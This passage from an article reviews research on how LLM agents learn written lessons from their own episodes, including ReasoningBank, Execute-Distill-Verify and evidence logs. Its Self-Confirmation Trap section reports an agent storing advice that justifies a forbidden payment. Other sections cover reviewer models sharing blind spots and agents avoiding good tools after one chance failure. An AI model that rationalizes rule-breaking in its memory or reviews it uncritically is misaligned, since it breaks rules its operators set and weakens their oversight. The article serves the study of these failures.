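
| Cause | Example | What happens if the agent carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome label | A script checks only that the registry accepted the upload, so it counts a broken package as a success. | The same script makes the same mistake every time. Another check, such as installing the package, would reveal it. |
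| Right label, wrong explanation | The tests passed on the second run, and the agent concludes that they are unreliable. | Every rerun after midnight seems to confirm this. Changing the clock would reveal the real cause. |
| Luck | A good upload tool fails once, and the agent decides to avoid it. | The agent never sees the tool succeed. If a bad tool had succeeded by luck, using it again would soon reveal its faults. |
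| Too broad a scope | The agent may safely skip a slow test for a change to the documentation, and starts skipping it for every release. | A later failure reveals the error, but only if a suitable case comes up and the verifier checks for it. |
| A changed world | The registry changes its login rules, or removes a limit on package size. | The old login fails at once. The agent may never discover that it can now upload larger packages. |

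Broadly worded lessons did the most damage in Tang and colleagues' preliminary study, which shows why the fourth cause matters. The two changes to the registry resemble those in Sutton and Barto's mazes, where Dyna-Q detected that its usual route was blocked but never found a shortcut that opened later.

Further execution generally tests only the actions an agent keeps taking. A lesson that recommends a bad action can cause failures that a competent verifier will notice, but a lesson that warns against a good action causes no such failures because the agent stops taking that action. In Nakayashiki's study, the lessons that followed a chance failure warned against good actions, which makes them more dangerous than an 11.6% rate on a single decision suggests.

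Suppose upload tool A works 90% of the time and tool B works 70% of the time, but the agent's only attempt with A happened to fail. The agent then uses B for 20 releases, and 14 succeed. Its records now show a 70% success rate for B and 0% for A. Another 200 releases with B would make B's rate more precise but add no information about A. *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* (2026) raises the related problem that a single agent has nothing to compare its experience with when judging whether a failure was due to chance or a real misunderstanding.

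The agent can correct a wrong lesson by occasionally trying the action it has learned to avoid. If it uses A for one release in ten, it will have five more results for A after 50 releases, and on average 4.5 of them will be successes. If A were in fact worse, with a success rate of 50%, these trials would lower the agent's overall success rate by only 2 percentage points. Such trials are reasonable when a failed upload does little harm, but not when the action might delete a customer's data.

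### Written memory still helps on balance

None of this makes written memory inherently harmful. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that extracts three kinds of tips from past episodes. Strategy tips come from clean successes, recovery tips from errors the agent fixed, and optimization tips from successes that took unnecessary steps. For example, an agent that emptied a shopping cart one item at a time can learn that a single command would have emptied it.

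The system merges similar tips and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task. On AppWorld tasks it had not learned from, it raised scenario goal completion by up to 14.3 points. This measure counts a scenario only if the agent solves every version of it. On complex tasks, the gain was 28.5 points, a 149% relative increase, which implies a rise from about 19% to 48%.

IBM's system also links each tip to the episode it came from, so developers can investigate bad advice. But when an episode has no outcome label, the system infers from the agent's own comments whether it succeeded, so it could store tips from episodes it wrongly judged successful.

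*Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) also reports gains from written memory. Its system, ReMe, adds lessons that prove useful and removes those that don't. On tests that included AppWorld, Qwen3-8B with this memory outperformed the larger Qwen3-14B without memory.

A memory can improve an agent's results overall even when many of its records are wrong. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, a language model approved about 1,780 of EHRAgent's episodes for storage, although the agent solved only about 750 tasks. More than half of the approved records must therefore have been wrong, but the agent still solved nearly twice as many tasks as with only its initial records. Part of the gain probably came from programs that gave the wrong answer but still showed which tables of a hospital database to search. With the strict check, EHRAgent's success rate was another 7.5 points higher.

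## Whether lessons can be judged without ground truth

EHRAgent's strict check compared each answer with a known one, but in most real work nobody has the answer in advance. If an agent replies to a complaint or plans a trip, no program can decide whether it did well. Researchers have tried three substitutes for a verifier: the agent judges its own episodes, other models review its lessons, or the system tracks how well each lesson works when the agent uses it.

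### An agent that judges its own episodes

ReasoningBank, which Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of that name, is a written memory for agents that get no verdict on their work. For each new task, it does the following:

1. The system finds the most similar past task and puts the lessons from it into the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. The same language model reads the task and the record of the attempt, and labels the episode a success or a failure. It never sees the correct answer.
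4. The model writes up to three lessons. After a success it explains what worked, and after a failure it explains what went wrong and how to prevent it.
5. The system adds the lessons to the memory and never removes any.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on WebArena and on SWE-bench Verified, a manually checked set of 500 software problems.

| Model | WebArena, no memory | WebArena, ReasoningBank | SWE-bench, no memory | SWE-bench, ReasoningBank |
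|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 | 34.2 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 46.3 | – | – |

Learning from failures accounted for part of the gain. On WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 39.0% without memory and 46.5% with lessons from apparent successes only. Adding lessons from apparent failures raised this to 49.7%, a difference of six tasks.

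On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 72.7% of episodes correctly. To test how much the errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced its labels with the true ones and then reversed a random share of them. Success rates were similar when 70% to 90% of the labels were right, and highest when all of them were. In a post for Google, Yan and Lee (2026) conclude that self-judgement doesn't need to be perfectly accurate.

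One likely reason is that the label only decides which of two instructions the model follows when it writes a lesson. The model still reads the real record, and advice such as "check which page you are on before loading more results" can be useful whether or not the episode succeeded. AgentDriver was more vulnerable to a bad judge because it reused whole outputs, including their errors.

But the experiment reversed labels at random, and a real judge's mistakes tend to follow a pattern. If a model treats a confirmation page as proof that an order went through, it will label every failed order that ends on one as a success, and the resulting lessons will all be biased in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues found that patterned errors harmed training far more than random ones did. Nobody has yet shown that written lessons avoid this problem.

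A judge's success labels are also less reliable on harder tasks, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose the judge is right 72.7% of the time about successes and failures alike. If the agent solves half of its tasks, about 73% of the episodes labelled as successes are real successes. If it solves only 10%, that share falls to 23%, so most of the "successful" strategies it stores will come from failures.

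Testing each lesson still requires a good judge, since FGSE stored many more harmful lessons when a language model replaced its verifiers.

### From judging to improving

ReasoningBank's results show that an agent can gain from judging itself, but not whether better judgement leads to more improvement. *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from ByteDance and two other organizations, studied that question with seven text games, including Minesweeper, Snake, Tetris and a version of Plants vs. Zombies.

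At every step, the agent chooses an action and predicts the score it will earn. The game computes the real score but hides it, so the agent has to learn from its own predictions. It practises for 30 episodes, usually under easier rules, such as two extra lives in Minesweeper. After every three practice episodes, it plays three test episodes under stricter or harder conditions, but it doesn't learn from these.

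Seven models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, used their practice games in two ways. In one version, the model read the full history of those games with its own scores. In the other, it read its own summary of what to repeat and what to avoid.

The first test was whether the model and the game agreed on which actions had earned a positive score. Over about 116,000 steps, they agreed 82% to 88% of the time in five games. Most steps in these games earn nothing, which makes high agreement easy to reach. If 85% of steps score zero, a model that always predicts zero will agree 85% of the time. Agreement was 67% in a game of trust against opponents with hidden strategies, and only 50% in a chess-like puzzle where the model had to give the exact positions of many pieces.

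They then tested whether periods of accurate judging led to larger gains in the next test. The correlation was practically zero (−0.01), so accurate judging, even when it comes from testing, does not seem to be enough to produce improvement. Shi and colleagues conclude that agents also have to turn a correct judgement into a rule they can carry out.

The examples support this. After practising Tetris, o3-mini wrote a summary that recommended looking at the current and next blocks together, trying different rotations and avoiding holes, and its play improved. For Snake, GPT-4o wrote that it should move towards the food and avoid walls, obstacles and its own body. This is correct but doesn't help decide which way to turn on a crowded board. Summaries did better than full histories in 25 of the 49 combinations of model and game, and worse in 21.

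The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score from only three test episodes is very noisy. Suppose practice raises an agent's chance of winning a game from 40% to 50%. The difference in win rate between a three-game test before practice and another after it would have a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, which would hide the 10-point gain almost completely. The agent also never sees the real scores in the main experiments, so those experiments can't show how much a perfect judge would have helped.

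Training a model on games it had judged itself was riskier than having it read about them. Qwen3-8B, a small model, trained on its own practice over 19 rounds. Its score in the trust game rose from 0 to as much as 30, but its score in Plants vs. Zombies fell from 23 to 6 after the first round and never recovered. Three other games showed no improvement.

Judging single steps may be especially hard. Shi and colleagues cite an audit in which Haiyue Zhang used executed replay to find which steps in ALFWorld episodes mattered. A language model's scores identified these steps no better than chance.

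### Different models for acting, writing and reviewing

An agent that judges itself can also store a lesson that recommends or justifies something it did wrong during an episode. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this the Self-Confirmation Trap in their preprint *Beyond Self-Reflection*.

In one example, the rules of a task forbid customers from using a travel certificate to pay for changes to a reservation. The agent tries this anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again, which still recommends the forbidden payment. If the agent had recorded that customers can't use certificates to pay for changes, the same failure would have produced a good lesson. The definition also excludes mistakes that first appear when a model writes the lesson.

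Their remedy, Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV), divides the work between three language models:

1. **Execute:** two different models each attempt the task twice from the same starting point, without seeing each other's work.
2. **Distill:** a third model compares the four episodes and picks the best one, putting compliance with the rules first, then accuracy, then efficiency. It writes one to three lessons, each with the conditions under which it applies.
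3. **Verify:** the two models that attempted the task separately check each lesson against all four records. The system stores a lesson only if both approve it.

The models receive the task's rules and the environment's responses, but no correct answers. Once the memory is complete, the system freezes it, and a single model uses it to solve tasks.

The next table compares EDV with simpler methods. In direct self-reflection, the agent writes a lesson after one attempt and stores it unchecked. The first two columns give the average success rate across the three customer-service domains of $\tau^2$-bench, where the same model, MiniMax-M2.1, solved the tasks. The last column comes from retail tasks on which at least one attempt failed. Three people labelled the stored lessons without knowing which method produced them.

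| Method | Tasks used to build the memory | New tasks | Stored lessons that fit the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 76.4% | 76.4% | – |
| Direct self-reflection | 77.7% | 76.5% | 22% |
| ReasoningBank | 79.0% | 77.9% | 16% |
| ReasoningBank, comparing four attempts per task | 82.3% | 81.1% | 11% |
| EDV | 86.6% | 85.1% | 5% |

EDV keeps most of its lead in the column for new tasks, which is the fairer test. The trap rates are less certain because the preprint doesn't report how many lessons each percentage is based on.

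Most of the improvement seems to come from the first two stages. On the retail tasks, EDV scored 87.1% without the review and 88.6% with it. A similar review raised the score of the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank only from 86.0% to 86.4%. Using different models for different roles helped about as much as the review, since EDV with one model in every role scored between 86.6% and 87.1%.

The review did improve the lessons themselves. Of the proposed lessons, 20% were wrong. One reviewer rejected 60% of the wrong ones and the other rejected 68%. Requiring both reviewers to approve a lesson raised this to 88% and left 3.5% of the stored lessons wrong, but it also rejected 18% of the correct lessons.

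Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a trap changes what an agent does later. They took new tasks for which the memory had retrieved a wrong lesson and ran them with that lesson, without it, and with a corrected version, 60 times each. The agent made the mistake in question in 50%, 30% and 20% of runs, respectively, and succeeded in 40%, 55% and 65%. The researchers chose these cases because a trap was present, so the figures don't show how much traps reduce an agent's performance overall. But they are more direct evidence of harm than a correlation between old and new lessons.

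### When reviewers share a blind spot

Requiring reviewers to agree unanimously looks very safe if their mistakes are unrelated. If each of three reviewers approves 20% of wrong lessons, all three approve $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of them.

Now suppose that one wrong lesson in ten lies in a blind spot they share, so all three approve it. Each reviewer still approves 20% of wrong lessons in total, and therefore one in nine of the rest. The share that all three approve is

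$$0.1+0.9\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3\approx 10.1\%.$$

Out of 200 wrong lessons, about 20 get through instead of one or two. Each reviewer looks exactly as accurate as before, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Adding reviewers hardly helps:

| Reviewers who must all approve | Wrong lessons stored, unrelated mistakes | Wrong lessons stored, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
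| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Reviewers could easily share a blind spot, like simulators trained on the same outdated manual, because language models learn from much of the same text. This weakness is more extreme in majority-vote rewards, where every vote comes from one model.

EDV's two reviewers individually missed 40% and 32% of the wrong lessons, and 12% got past both. If their mistakes had been unrelated, $0.40\times 0.32$, or 12.8%, would have got past both, so there is no sign of a shared blind spot. But the test was probably too small to detect one. The smallest pool that fits the published percentages has 125 lessons, 25 of them wrong, and both reviewers missed three of those. In a pool that size, the expected number missed by both is 3.2 if their mistakes are unrelated and 4.3 if they share a blind spot covering a tenth of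 the wrong lessons. The test also relied on people to identify the wrong lessons, so an error that both the people and the reviewers missed would have counted as a correct lesson.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that different models may share errors, and that a model that made a mistake while acting may approve it as a reviewer. Their reviewers also received earlier lessons in the same part of the prompt as the official rules, so they could mistake an old error for policy. The review also doesn't execute anything. For the travel-certificate lesson, retrying once with the steps reordered would have produced another rejection, regardless of what the reviewers believed.

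### Keeping evidence on each rule

A system can also accept lessons with little screening and withdraw the ones that turn out badly. The workshop paper *Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to environments that change. An agent that keeps every rule will follow outdated ones, but if it deletes a rule that has stopped working, it has to relearn it when the old conditions return.

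The system has three layers. Rules state when to act and what to do. Each rule has an evidence log that records every episode in which the system evaluated it, whether it helped, and under what conditions. Skills form the top layer and tell the agent which rules to prefer, how to resolve conflicts, and when not to act.

Three roles, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, update the layers after each batch of episodes. A critic compares how the agent reasoned with and without the rules, in light of what happened. A proposer adds the critic's findings to the logs and suggests new rules. A curator then withdraws rules whose evidence is consistently bad and revises the skills. The agent no longer sees withdrawn rules, but the system keeps them and their logs so it can avoid proposing the same bad rules again, or bring them back if conditions change.

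The system never rewrites a rule in place. If it changed "rerun a failed test" to "rerun a failed test once", the evidence for the first wording would not apply to the second.

Cui and colleagues tested this on forecasts for the shares of Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The agent saw a chart of the last 20 trading days and predicted the next five. It learned from data from 2013 to 2016, and the researchers tested it on data from 2017. The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk, and the drawdown is the largest fall from a peak.

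| How the agent handled its rules | Correct direction | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 51.2% | 0.53 | 34.5% |
| Kept every rule | 46.3% | −0.12 | 35.2% |
| Scored and rewrote rules | 51.1% | 0.36 | 24.4% |
| Evidence logs, withdrawal and skills | 56.5% | 1.00 | 13.0% |

Keeping every rule was worse than having none, which fits Xiong and colleagues' result for an agent that stored every episode. The full system did best on every measure, but the paper doesn't separate the effect of the logs from that of the skills.

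The test also covers only five shares in one year of a mostly rising market, and the table doesn't include an agent that always predicts a rise. Several of the learned skills concern recoveries after a fall, so part of the gain may come from predicting rises more often. The researchers ran each evaluation five times, which measures how much the model's answers vary but not how the rules would do in another year.

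This design still relies on ground truth, but the agent can get it from the market within days. A forecast also doesn't affect the price, so the system can check the forecasts the agent would make with and without a rule against the same outcome. The release agent can't make this comparison, because it can upload a package in only one way at a time.

Evidence also builds slowly. Suppose the release agent normally succeeds 80% of the time, and a bad rule lowers this to 60%. With reliable outcomes, an ordinary statistical test needs about 29 uses of the rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. By then, the rule has caused about six extra failures. If the agent labels the outcomes itself and is right only 72.7% of the time, the apparent drop shrinks from 20 points to 9, and the test needs about 180 uses. If the agent always mistakes this rule's failures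 for successes, the drop will never appear in the log.

### Cost, errors caught and what the environment must provide

| | ReasoningBank | Execute-Distill-Verify | Amazon's evidence logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4.3% more tokens per task than no memory | 85% more tokens to build the memory than direct self-reflection, compared with 10% more for ReasoningBank | No figure in the paper; each batch needs comparisons with and without the rules, and three further roles |
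| Errors caught | Labels 72.7% of episodes correctly; 16% of stored lessons fit the trap | Rejects 88% of wrong lessons; 5% of stored lessons fit the trap | No count of wrong rules; withdraws them only after use |
| Needed from the real environment | One attempt per task | Four attempts at the same task from the same starting point | A real outcome for each episode, even if it arrives late |

ReasoningBank adds little overhead partly because its lessons help the agent finish in fewer steps, which offsets some of the computation used for judging. EDV's memory also reduced later computation, with the agent using 21% fewer tokens on the retail tasks than it did without memory. The memory may therefore save more tokens than it took to build if the agent reuses the lessons often enough.

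The choice will often depend on the bottom row. An agent can't cancel the same customer's booking four times, so EDV needs a resettable copy of the system. An agent that gives advice may never learn whether the advice worked, so its evidence logs would contain only its own opinion. ReasoningBank's approach can be used almost anywhere, but it gives the least protection against a consistently wrong judge.

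Developers can also combine these methods. They could have other models review a lesson before the agent stores it, then track the lesson's results in a log. If they can check only a few outcomes, they could focus on the lessons the agent uses most.

### An experiment that would compare them fairly

The published results are not enough to rank the three approaches. Only ReasoningBank and EDV have been tested on the same tasks, by EDV's developers, and only Amazon's system used real outcomes.

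A fair experiment would use an environment with a reliable verifier and hide its verdicts from the agents, as *S³Gym* does. Every method would get the same underlying models, the same sequence of tasks, and the same budget of tokens and attempts. The researchers would compare at least these versions:

- an agent without memory, which spends its extra budget on more attempts;
- self-judgement with one attempt per task, and with four;
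- review by different models, and by copies of one model;
- evidence logs based on self-judged outcomes, on real outcomes for 10% of episodes, and on all real outcomes;
- lessons that the hidden verifier has tested, to show the best result possible.

The environment should deliberately include a rule that contradicts what all the models have read. For example, a practice registry could silently discard any package with a version number above 2. All the reviewers would then predict that the upload will work, and the experiment would show which methods detect that it doesn't. Changing another rule halfway through would test how quickly each method withdraws an outdated lesson.

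The researchers would then use the verifier to count the wrong lessons each method stored, the good ones it rejected, and the failures each wrong lesson caused before the system withdrew it. They should test the agents on new tasks, including some that look similar but where a lesson doesn't apply, and repeat the experiment with the tasks in different orders. Distinguishing a trap rate of 5% from one of 11% with 80% power would take about 320 independent lessons per method.
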